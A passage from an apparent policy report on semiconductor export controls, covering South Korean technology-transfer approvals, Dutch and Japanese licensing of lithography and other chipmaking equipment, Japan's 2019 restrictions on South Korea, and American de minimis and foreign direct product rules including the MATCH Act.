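At its October meeting, the committee discussed tougher measures against leaks, approvals of core-technology exports, and the results of an effort to simplify export reviews, according to 안 (2026), in *칼 빼든 정부, 산업부에 특사경 도입*. The government seems to be trying to stop unauthorised transfers while making it easier for Korean companies to expand abroad. Without figures on refusals or on the conditions officials ask for, it is hard to tell whether the approval system keeps much technology in the country.

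### The Korean memory plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix built or bought large plants in China before the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to the country in 2022. Samsung's plant in Xi'an produces about 40% of the company's NAND. SK Hynix's plant in Dalian, which it bought from Intel, is the only NAND factory of its American subsidiary, Solidigm. SK Hynix also makes DRAM in Wuxi, and analysts have usually estimated that the site accounts for around 40% of the company's DRAM output. Both companies make their HBM in South Korea.

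Samsung and SK Hynix are now upgrading their NAND lines in China. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, relayed a Reuters report that Samsung is converting Xi'an from about 200 layers to 286. It aims to produce 5,000 wafers a month by December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later. SK Hynix wants to move Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more. The companies want to match their plants in Korea, according to 箫雨 (2026), in *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片*. A rule like Taiwan's would clearly prohibit these upgrades.

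Samsung's 286-layer process is far above the 128-layer limit, so sending it to Xi'an needs Korean approval. The requirement is less clear for Dalian, because its technology came from Intel and Korean law would probably apply only to what SK Hynix has added from Korea.

Korean approval covers know-how, and the plants also need American machines, such as etching tools. The companies therefore need American permission as well, and its form has changed since 2022:

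- At first the United States waived its equipment restrictions for foreign-owned plants in China.
- In August 2025 the Commerce Department revoked these standing authorisations as a "Biden-era loophole". It said it would license equipment to keep existing plants running, but not to expand or upgrade them.
- In 2026 the companies worked under annual licences that allow suppliers to ship certain equipment and technology in limited quantities. SK Hynix was negotiating a separate 2027 licence for Dalian in November, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

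The upgrades are hard to reconcile with the 2025 policy. SK Hynix reportedly has clearance to make chips with up to 240 layers at Dalian, and Samsung says its work in Xi'an complies with American rules and does not add capacity. But Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment the United States had licensed. The United States may tolerate a conversion that leaves output unchanged, or the companies may be going as far as older permissions and equipment allow.

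American officials have been firmer about expansion. SK Hynix wanted to fill empty factory space in Dalian and argued that the revenue would help pay for two Solidigm NAND plants in New York, an investment of about US$45 billion. AsiaOne reported that in late October Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, held to the policy against upgrades and expansion, though the department had not formally refused. SK Hynix also needed the Treasury to waive its restrictions on outbound investment, and the Treasury was waiting for Commerce. Solidigm gave up its option on the New York site in early December, according to *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

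The Chinese analysts in Ma's article blame American controls for the loss of the investment. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Solidigm had other problems, including a stock market listing it stopped pursuing because of market conditions. Still, the company had made Dalian central to its plan. A denial control is supposed to leave allies free to build elsewhere, but here it may have deprived the United States of two factories because an ally's finances were tied to China.

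The controls may also have helped a Chinese competitor. YMTC, China's main NAND maker, raised its share of the Chinese NAND market from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Omdia. Samsung's share fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. YMTC already makes a small number of 294-layer chips, so keeping the Korean plants at 200 layers would deny China little. However, YMTC could have gained share even without the controls, because China wants to buy domestic chips.

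South Korea can block an upgrade to a plant such as Xi'an by withholding the process technology, and the United States can do so by withholding the tools. The American veto is stronger in practice because the companies must apply for a licence every year just to keep their existing plants supplied.

### Samsung's fab in Texas

Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, is meant to run the company's newest process, 2 nm, and Tesla has ordered AI chips from it. Taiwan's N-2 rule would forbid such a plant. South Korea's strategic list covers contract manufacturing at 14 nm and finer, so Samsung needs approval, but the minister can grant it without requiring the Texas plant to lag behind Samsung's plants in Korea.

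Neither owning the American subsidiary nor already having a plant in nearby Austin exempts Samsung from the review. Shin & Kim's list of acts subject to review includes passing core technology to a new factory of a foreign affiliate that already received it under an earlier export approval, so the ministry can decide again for each new plant.

South Korea has less reason than Taiwan to refuse approval. Samsung is a distant second to TSMC in contract manufacturing and needs American customers, so holding back its best logic process would mostly help TSMC. The government would have more to lose in memory, where Korean companies lead. SK Hynix plans to open an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in 2028, and the plant's technology would need approval under the protected list's entry on stacked DRAM assembly. The decision on that plant will be a better test of whether South Korea wants to keep its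 most valuable AI technology at home.

### Engineers who leave for Chinese companies

Export approvals do little about engineers who change employers. The strategic-industries law lets a company ask the minister to designate key employees. The company can then sign contracts that bar these employees from moving to foreign competitors for a set period and require them to report new jobs after they leave. If there is a serious concern about a leak, the company can also ask the government for their immigration records, which would show trips abroad.

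These powers are limited because the employee must agree to the contract and the constitution protects the freedom to choose an occupation. The October 2026 plan included a commitment to look for further ways to keep key staff without unduly restricting that freedom, such as incentives and better information about where people go.

The best-known conviction involves CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker. A former Samsung department head surnamed Kim joined CXMT in 2016 and passed it information about Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process. In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison and a fine of 200 million won, about US$140,000. A former employee of a Samsung supplier received a shorter sentence in the same case. Both sentences were open to appeal.

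The seven-year sentence was substantial, but it came too late to protect the process. CXMT had begun selling its own DRAM in 2019, more than five years before the verdict. Kim's fine was also small compared with the cost of developing a new DRAM generation, which helps explain why the government wants to tie damages to research spending.

In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people over leaks of Samsung's next-generation DRAM technology to CXMT. They said one researcher had copied hundreds of process steps into a notebook by hand, which download monitoring would not catch.

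*Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026), a note by Yulchon, another Korean law firm, finds that courts in this related field frequently impose only suspended sentences or fines, even for large unauthorised exports. Higher maximum penalties will deter few people if they expect such an outcome. The ministry wants the courts to raise their sentencing guidelines, which could matter more than another increase in the statutory fine.

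### HBM as South Korea's point of control

South Korea could in principle track or limit most of the memory that goes into AI accelerators, because SK Hynix and Samsung dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and Micron could not quickly replace them.

The two technology laws give the government only part of that control. They cover the knowledge needed to make HBM, so they can slow a new producer from emerging in China or Indiana. SK Hynix does not need permission under these laws to ship finished stacks to a packaging plant in Taiwan. South Korea licenses exports of sensitive goods under a separate law, the Foreign Trade Act, which would be the natural place for a rule on who may buy HBM.

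The strategic-industries law does give the government one power over the chips themselves. If a natural disaster or a sudden change in trade conditions threatens supply and could seriously disrupt the economy, the government can adjust companies' production and supply plans, including by prioritizing domestic buyers. It can also intervene in storage and transport and request data from the companies. South Korea faced such a threat in 2019, when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it.

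In an emergency, the government could legally influence how much HBM Samsung and SK Hynix make and where it goes. But the cabinet must deliberate first, each intervention can last at most six months, and the stated aim is to stabilise supply. A lasting limit on memory for AI chips would need a different legal basis.

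## Dutch and Japanese licensing of chipmaking machines and materials

TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix buy most of their lithography machines from the Netherlands and many of their other tools and chemicals from Japan. Both countries require export licences for the most advanced of these products. The rules formally apply to almost every foreign buyer, but they mainly restrict China. Both countries define the controlled products by physical measurements, so understanding which machines each rule covers takes some basic optics.

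### Resolution, repeated exposures and overlay

Officials use measurable properties to define which chipmaking machines to restrict. A ban on exporting "5 nm machines" would not be useful, since a fab can use one lithography machine for several generations of chips. A list of model names would not last, because the maker could modify a model and rename it.

For a lithography machine, the obvious property is resolution, the finest pattern it can print in one exposure:

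R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here R is the half-pitch, meaning the width of one line in a grid of equal lines and gaps, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but putting water between the lens and the wafer raises it to 1.35. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the mask, the angle of the light and the light-sensitive coating. It cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.28 is close to the practical limit. With that value:

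- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm
- EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 11 nm

An immersion machine can still make finer patterns by exposing the same layer more than once. At a 40 nm half-pitch, its lines repeat every 80 nm. Printing a second set of lines in the gaps of the first reduces that spacing to 40 nm, and four interleaved sets reduce it to 20 nm, slightly finer than a single EUV exposure can print at the resolution above.

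The difficulty is aligning each set with the others. The alignment error, called overlay, matters more as the gaps between lines shrink. With four interleaved sets, lines and gaps are each about 10 nm wide. If a machine aligns two neighbouring sets to the same reference marks, each with an independent error of up to 2.4 nm, the error between the two sets is about √2 × 2.4, or 3.4 nm, which is a third of the gap. If the machine's overlay is 1.5 nm, the error is 2.1 nm, a fifth of the gap. Either error would hardly matter if the gap were 40 nm. Overlay therefore largely determines how fine a pattern a fab can make with an older machine, and officials can use it to distinguish between immersion machines that have about the same resolution.

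Raaijmakers, in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*, traces ASML's overlay error from 3 nm on the NXT:1950i platform of 2010 to 1.4 nm on the NXT:2000i and 1 nm on the NXT:2050i. The NXT:2050i exposes 295 wafers an hour, up from 175 on the NXT:1950i. Speed matters because a layer that takes four exposures cuts the NXT:2050i's output to about 74 wafers an hour, and each exposure usually needs its own coating and etching.

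Fabs can also increase the number of lines without aligning several sets of them. They deposit a thin film on the sides of each printed line and then remove the line, leaving two narrow walls in its place. The thickness of the film sets the spacing. Overlay still matters for the later exposures that cut these lines to length and connect them to other layers, but much of the precision comes from deposition and etching tools. Controlling lithography machines alone would do fairly little to restrict this method, and both countries have added deposition and etching tools to their control lists.

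### The Dutch rules since 2019

The Netherlands has not licensed the export of an EUV machine to China since 2019. These machines are easy to define by wavelength alone, without an overlay figure, because theirs is far below 193 nm. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. The company denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). A buyer would struggle to run an EUV machine in secret for long because ASML's engineers do so much of the upkeep, but hiding one to take it apart would be easier.

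Immersion machines came next. A ministerial order in the Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), took effect on 1 September 2023. It requires a licence for immersion machines that meet two conditions:

- They can print features of 45 nm or less, by the resolution formula with k₁ set at 0.25.
- Their maximum "dedicated chuck overlay" is 1.50 nm or less.

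The first condition in effect covers only immersion machines. With k₁ at 0.25, an immersion machine resolves about 36 nm, while a 193 nm machine that doesn't use water and has an aperture of about 0.93 resolves only 52 nm. The second condition narrows the group to the best immersion machines. Dedicated chuck overlay is the alignment error between two patterns exposed by the same machine. Fabs often use different machines for different layers, which increases the error, so the threshold reflects a machine performing close to its best.

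The 2023 order also covered some deposition tools and pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off EUV masks. It therefore affected ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, as well as ASML, as van Gerven reported in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*. An exporter must name the end user and final destination, and customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of intended use. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can revoke it if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions, or if foreign and security policy requires it. In January 2024 the government revoked licences for two of ASML's most advanced immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan's interview study of former American and Dutch officials.

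In September 2024 a second order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), extended Dutch licensing to immersion machines with overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. The United States had claimed control over these machines the year before, but only when they were destined for advanced chip production. The Dutch government took over the licensing and requires a licence whatever the machines' intended use. ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The company called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

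A third order took effect on 1 April 2025. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added mainly equipment that helps a fab get more out of the machines it has:

- Inspection systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller.
- Tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, if they also have certain features that make them fast enough for production.
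- Deposition tools for metals such as molybdenum and ruthenium, and tools for cleaning metal and oxide surfaces.
- Software that optimises the patterns on masks for DUV lithography.
- Equipment that raises the speed of a controlled lithography machine by at least 1%.

The Dutch list grew from 8 types of equipment in 2023 to 12 in 2024 and 27 in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*. Some of the new thresholds cover equipment well short of the leading edge. *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (van Gerven, 2025), in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, compares the 21 nm limit for inspection systems with the defects that concern leading-edge fabs, which are smaller than 10 nm. The 21 nm limit makes sense if the aim is to stop a buyer from improving yields on older processes.

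The European Union then took over part of the Dutch list on 15 November 2025. The EU's common list has since covered machines with overlay of 1.50 nm or less, while the Netherlands still controls those from 1.50 to 2.40 nm nationally, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025).

| ASML machine | Property that decides its status | Licensing position |
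|---|---|---|
| NXT:1950i, as introduced | Overlay of 3 nm | Outside both overlay bands |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | Dutch licence since 7 September 2024 |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Dutch order from 1 September 2023, EU list since 15 November 2025 |
| EUV machines | Wavelength of 13.5 nm | Licence required, and none for China since 2019 |

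Trade with China remains large under these limits. Chinese customers provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. Much of the equipment ASML makes falls outside both bands, and the rest can be exported with a licence.

### What the EU legal frame requires

EU Regulation 2021/821 governs exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its common control list, Annex I, applies in every member state. Article 9 lets a member state add items for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands issued its orders under that article. According to the 2023 order, the machines make chips that can be crucial to advanced weapons, so the government needs to check the end user and end use before export.

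In written answers to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that export control under the EU regulation is country-neutral, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that a control is not an export ban. The MATCH Act, a bill then before the US Congress, would instead have allies presume that applications to export to China should be denied.

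In practice, the Dutch licensing requirement works much like a ban on sales to China. When the first order came out, van Gerven wrote that the rules did not mention China but that it was no secret the government would probably refuse applications for Chinese customers. The record on EUV supports the same conclusion. The government can still legally approve a sale to China, which lets it respond to changing circumstances and deny that it is singling out one country.

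Because the Dutch controls are country-neutral, ASML needs a licence to send a controlled machine to Taiwan or the United States just as it does for China. Dutch customs should therefore hold a record of the intended end user of each controlled machine that leaves the EU, which could be useful for international oversight. The government expected 24 initial applications under the 2023 order and 20 per year after that. Since ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 alone, one licence must often cover several machines, so officials would also need the shipping records to count the machines.

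The Dutch order leaves a gap for machines that first move to another EU country. Moving a machine from the Netherlands to a fab in Germany is not an export under EU law and needs no licence under these rules. If the German fab later sold the machine to a buyer in Asia, the export would be from Germany, where a Dutch order does not automatically apply. The EU listing closed this gap for machines with overlay of 1.50 nm or less, but it remains for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i unless the other member state acts.

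Governments traditionally agree common control lists in groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, where 42 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Decisions there require unanimity, and Russia is a member. The EU therefore also used its 2025 update to include items that its member states supported but such groups could not agree on, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). Besides the lithography machines, the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists new entries for dry etching, deposition, EUV masks, scanning electron microscopes and know-how for the newest type of transistor.

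### Servicing and spare parts

The Dutch rules cover some of the support that a listed lithography machine needs after the sale, including specially designed parts and accessories and software specially designed for the machine's "use". They also cover technology necessary for its use, which can include drawings and repair instructions. In EU export law, "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair. An exporter therefore needs a licence to send a purpose-built lens part to China for an NXT:1980i, or to email a controlled repair procedure there.

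The orders leave at least three gaps. Ordinary pumps, cables and valves are not specially designed for a controlled machine, so a fab can buy them elsewhere. An engineer already living in China can clean and adjust a machine using local knowledge and parts. The orders also do not specify how officials should treat parts for a machine that ASML delivered legally before the controls began. Under a case-by-case system, the government can approve such parts for years and then stop.

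The Dutch government could therefore gradually degrade Chinese fabs by refusing them parts, but it has no general ban on servicing their machines. Sjoerdsma's answers imply this, because they describe a licence requirement for maintaining delivered machines as something the American bill would add. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, describes the bill as stricter, saying it would bar ASML from servicing machines already sold to Chinese customers.

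The most specific limit on support is the rule on speed upgrades. ASML could once have helped existing customers by making their controlled machines faster, but since April 2025, equipment that raises a machine's hourly wafer output by even 1% has needed a licence. The rule matters most to fabs that rely on repeated exposures.

### Japan's licensing system

Japan's controls are based on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which covers goods in Article 48 and technology in Article 25. In both cases the exporter needs a licence from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which specifies the controlled items in a ministerial order. METI can therefore change technical limits without a new law.

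On 23 July 2023 the ministry added 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment. METI gave its aim as preventing military use, and said it had also considered other countries' latest controls. Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023) groups the additions by production step:

| Step | Types of equipment added |
|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 |
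| Lithography | 4 |
| Cleaning | 3 |
| Etching | 3 |
| Heat treatment | 1 |
| Inspection | 1 |

Almost half the entries concern deposition and only four concern lithography, which reflects what Japan sells. Nikon is ASML's only competitor in immersion lithography and has a much smaller market share, but Japanese firms supply equipment for nearly every other step.

Japan's rules apply whatever the destination, as CSIS notes in *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), though much of the press coverage treated them as aimed at China. Exports to China need an individual permit, while exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). Japan's system is less neutral than the Dutch one, and it probably gives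 officials less detail about sales to friendly countries.

CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) describes Japan's addition of 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls as a first step in cooperation with like-minded countries. An official committee had recommended such cooperation in 2021. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export control, plays down the American request that preceded the rules, while Jiji Press mentions it directly.

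As of April 2026, an older Japanese lithography clause, which CISTEC reproduces in its guidance, still used 0.35 for the constant k₁ in the resolution formula, where the Dutch rules use 0.25. With the Japanese value, an immersion machine has a calculated resolution of 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50 nm, and falls outside the clause's 45 nm limit. To meet that limit, the machine would need a numerical aperture of 1.50, which is impossible in water because water's refractive index is only about 1.44. The clause does cover EUV machines, through a separate test for wavelengths below 193 nm. Japan therefore needed another entry to cover immersion machines. The same part of the list covers parts and accessories.

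METI has revised the list almost every year since:

- In September 2024 it changed thresholds for some of the 23 types, including a lithography entry, to keep competition fair with exporters in other countries. It also added know-how for designing and making gate-all-around transistors, the type that 2 nm processes use. METI's slides give the start date as 8 September, one day after the Dutch extended their overlay limit.
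- On 28 May 2025 a larger set of changes took effect, according to METI's outline. The draft added or tightened controls on 22 types of chip equipment, Asia Business Daily reported, covering lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection.
- A further revision of controls on important and emerging technologies took effect on 14 February 2026, as METI had announced the previous November.

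The 2025 draft also covered AI chips that can exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and computers that contain them. Japan makes few such chips, but its companies import many and could resell them. This entry may be more useful for tracking chips than another limit on deposition tools, because it brings finished accelerators under Japanese licensing.

The draft also required officials to approve recipients in advance, even in trusted countries, before general licences could be used to transfer know-how such as that behind EUV photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. South Korea kept its easier terms. Japan also planned to extend a separate list of "important controlled technologies", which is meant to prevent leaks of industrial know-how, from ten entries to 15. Three of the additions concern battery materials, so the government seems to be protecting an industrial lead as well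 as keeping technology from armies. The list is therefore closer to a retention rule than anything in the Dutch orders.

Other proposals addressed diversion. Japan has "catch-all" rules, under which METI can require a licence for an unlisted item if it might help make weapons. In January 2025 the ministry proposed applying these rules to trusted partner countries as well, in cases where it notifies the exporter of a risk that the goods will be diverted to another country. CISTEC lists this as a measure against routing goods through partner countries. METI would have to learn of the risk first, so the rule would work best where the partner shares its trade records.

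### Photoresist, coating and etching

Japan's strongest position is in materials and the tools that handle them. Industry estimates usually put Japanese companies' share of the photoresist market at around 90%, and their share of the resist for EUV even higher. Tokyo Electron has a similar share of the machines that spread the resist on a wafer and develop it after exposure. Tokyo Electron is also one of a few large suppliers of etching machines, along with the American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials, so Japan alone could not stop a buyer from getting those machines.

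A fab cannot quickly switch photoresists, because each product has to suit the machine's light, the pattern and the etching step that follows, and engineers may spend many months testing a replacement. Fabs also use up resist, so a government that stopped deliveries would affect a fab within months, once its stocks ran down or expired, whereas a ban on new machines leaves the installed ones running. A licensing authority could therefore use materials, like servicing, to put pressure on existing fabs.

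Buyers can also restrict the trade. In September 2026, China required importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to form silicon films, to pay provisional deposits of up to 99.2% while an investigation continued (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Beijing said that Japanese suppliers, including Shin-Etsu Chemical, were dumping the gas and harming Chinese producers. China probably would not have made the gas so expensive for its own fabs unless it expected them to find enough elsewhere, so Japan's overall strength in chip materials does not give it the same power over every chemical.

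### The 2019 restrictions on South Korea

Japan has already restricted chip materials to a partner. On 4 July 2019 it began requiring individual licences for three chemicals bound for South Korea, which exporters had previously shipped under general permits:

- Photoresist, including the type for EUV.
- Hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning.
- Fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film for flexible displays.

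The Japanese government cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls. Most Koreans saw the move as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people forced to work for them before 1945. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations, which extended the stricter treatment to many other goods.

South Korea was highly exposed. According to its trade figures for early 2019, Japan supplied about 94% of its imports of the polyimide, 92% of photoresist and 44% of hydrogen fluoride. Individual licences could take up to 90 days, and no one outside the ministry knew which it would grant. However, Japan began approving some shipments in August and eased the rules for photoresist in December. Samsung and SK Hynix drew on stocks, looked for other suppliers and kept their fabs running.

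The effects differed by chemical. Korean companies learned to make purer hydrogen fluoride, and within two years imports of it from Japan had fallen by more than 80%. Photoresist was harder to replace. Korean buyers got some from Belgium, reportedly from a joint venture of the Japanese company JSR. The American company DuPont agreed to develop EUV resist in South Korea, but Japanese firms remained the main suppliers of photoresist overall. Display makers could replace the polyimide with very thin glass in some products.

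Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, uses the case to show how coercion can break up a regional supply chain, and says South Korea built up domestic industries to decouple from Japan. This account fits hydrogen fluoride much better than photoresist. Japan's high market share let it alarm South Korea, but its lasting loss was greatest where South Korea could most easily find or build an alternative. No such alternative exists for EUV machines today, so the Dutch could probably use their advantage for longer before a customer replaced them.

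The dispute also suggests why a chipmaking country might hesitate to rely on a partner's licensing office as part of an international agreement. Japan changed the procedure for exports to South Korea under its ordinary security law but never banned them, and this was still enough to make the South Korean government spend heavily on substitutes.

The special treatment of the three chemicals ended in March 2023, after about three years and eight months, and only after a change of government in Seoul and a summit between the two leaders. On 21 July 2023 Japan put South Korea back on its list of trusted destinations, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023). The new controls on chipmaking equipment began two days later, and South Korea was among the countries that qualified for the simpler procedure.

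## American claims over foreign-made equipment and how far allies can resist

From late 2023 until September 2024, ASML needed an American licence to send certain immersion machines to advanced Chinese fabs, even though it assembles them in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, and they never pass through the United States. American law reaches such machines through the de minimis rule, which applies to products containing American parts, and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which applies to products made using American technology. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would use both rules against allies whose export controls are weaker than American ones.

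### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

Suppose ASML wants to ship an NXT:1980i to a fab in Shanghai. The machine costs $60 million, to take a round number. It contains a laser from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, and some American software, worth $9 million together. The de minimis rule compares the two values:

American share = controlled American content / price of the machine = 9 / 60 = 15%

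Only American content that would itself need an American licence for the same destination counts toward the limit. The limit is normally 25% for China and 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. ASML could therefore ship a machine with 15% such content to China without an American licence, but would need one to ship it to Iran.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department lowered the limit on controlled American content to zero for machines in the NXT:1980i's overlay band if they were going to a fab that makes advanced chips, so a single controlled American part was enough to require a licence. The zero limit did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, which returned the decision to Dutch officials but also put in place a control that Washington had wanted all along.

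The FDPR takes no account of the American share. Whether it applies depends on four questions:

1. Did American technology or software produce the item, or the main equipment of the plant that made it? Since December 2024, a single chip inside a piece of chipmaking equipment can be enough, if American technology produced that chip.
2. Is the item on the rule's list of products?
3. Is it going to a country or company that the rule covers?
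4. Does the rule exempt the country it is leaving?

If the item meets the first three tests and has no exemption, the exporter needs a licence from the Commerce Department. Almost any modern machine meets the test of American origin, because it contains many chips and nearly all chips are designed with American software.

The US Commerce Department issued two foreign direct product rules (FDPRs) for chipmaking equipment in December 2024. One covers listed machines going anywhere in China, and the other covers a wider range of equipment going to particular blacklisted companies. The rules exempt equipment exported from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had already put comparable controls into their own law. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel did not get the exemption. ASML can therefore ship the NXT:1980i from Veldhoven with only a Dutch licence,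 while a South Korean fab would need American permission to resell the same machine to a Chinese buyer. The same package of rules requires American licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) bound for China, including memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea.

The United States cannot station inspectors at a Dutch factory, so it relies on penalties to enforce the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). A foreign company that ignored the rule would risk fines, the seizure of its American assets and the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Losing American technology would be the most serious penalty for ASML, because it makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy and Cymer builds their light source in California.

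### The US-Dutch talks of 2022 to 2024

The Dutch controls on immersion machines came out of negotiations with Washington. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment to China and began asking allies to follow. President Biden raised immersion machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, concluded a deal with the Dutch that neither side published. The Netherlands announced its first overlay limit in June.

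The Dutch government then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping restricted machines to China until January 2024. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. American officials objected soon after learning of the licences. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, raised the matter with ASML's chief executive in November 2023, and the Dutch revoked licences for the most advanced models two months later.

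Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials of both governments about these talks. The study, so far a preview of a longer paper, tests the popular idea that a middle-sized country controlling a chokepoint can influence a great power, because the great power knows the country could cut off supply. ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as such a country could hope for. If it gave the Netherlands no leverage over the United States, weaker chokepoints would be unlikely to help other middle-sized countries.

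Some evidence suggests that the Dutch did have influence. The October 2022 controls hurt American companies first, Lam Research most of all, and the American official in charge called them a "down payment" towards an agreement. They also addressed a Dutch complaint that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese fabs manage without EUV. Washington waited nine months after the January deal before it claimed control over any more Dutch machines. That claim gave the Dutch some protection from Chinese retaliation, because they could say the Americans had forced them.

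Dylan finds the opposing evidence stronger. The United States would not have restricted its own companies in 2022 unless it expected the controls to slow Chinese chipmaking. The American and Dutch governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch rules in advance, so most of the apparent Dutch delay was planned. Interviewees generally thought that the Netherlands would not have acted when it did without American pressure. Many of the former American officials, one of whom called the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) a "pistol on the table", wished they had pushed harder.

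Those officials gave two main reasons for not using the FDPR against the Dutch sooner. The more important was that the Biden administration valued its alliances and preferred to persuade. Some also worried that foreign companies would "design out" American parts, which would weaken American influence in the long run. No former American official cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

That finding is good evidence that the Dutch made no credible threat, but weaker evidence about whether they could have made one, because they never tried. The study also gives too little weight to the worry about designing out American components. A customer who can eventually buy elsewhere has some bargaining power, though here it belongs more to ASML than to the Dutch government and takes years to use.

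The study covers a single case, and the interviewees were explaining their own decisions after leaving office. A former Biden official may prefer to remember restraint as loyalty to allies rather than as caution. But if loyalty was the main reason, the Dutch were protected only while US officials remained loyal to them.

Dylan concludes that a country needs to meet three conditions to get real leverage from a chokepoint:

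- The great power cannot easily replace what the country controls.
- Losing access would cost the great power more than it would cost the country itself.
- The country can withstand retaliation for long enough, whether in the same supply chain or in other areas such as finance and defence.

A Dutch embargo on EUV machines would badly hurt American chip companies, but it would also wreck ASML's business, and the United States could respond by withholding the light sources the machines need or by applying pressure through banks or NATO.

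### The MATCH Act

Two texts of the MATCH Act date from April 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is a revision by the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

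Both texts combine two kinds of control. Countrywide controls cover machines and components that China cannot yet make well in large numbers, and apply to every destination in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Senate text defines this group by whether advanced chipmakers elsewhere would accept the Chinese tool as readily as the market leader's, and whether Chinese makers could supply 75% of demand from those four countries. It also lists some equipment outright, including all immersion DUV machines and the tools that make the vertical connections through stacked chips used in HBM. Fabs that foreign companies already own in China would be exempt, so Samsung and SK Hynix could keep their memory plants there supplied.

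The second kind of control applies to particular Chinese companies and covers far more products, including ordinary ones with any controlled American content. The Senate text names Huawei and Hua Hong, includes SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference to an earlier law, and covers every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. It also covers these companies' subsidiaries and any company with a joint research agreement with them. Under the existing blacklist, Commerce officials assess each subsidiary separately and may approve licences. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* points out that a new subsidiary or joint venture would fall under the bill automatically.

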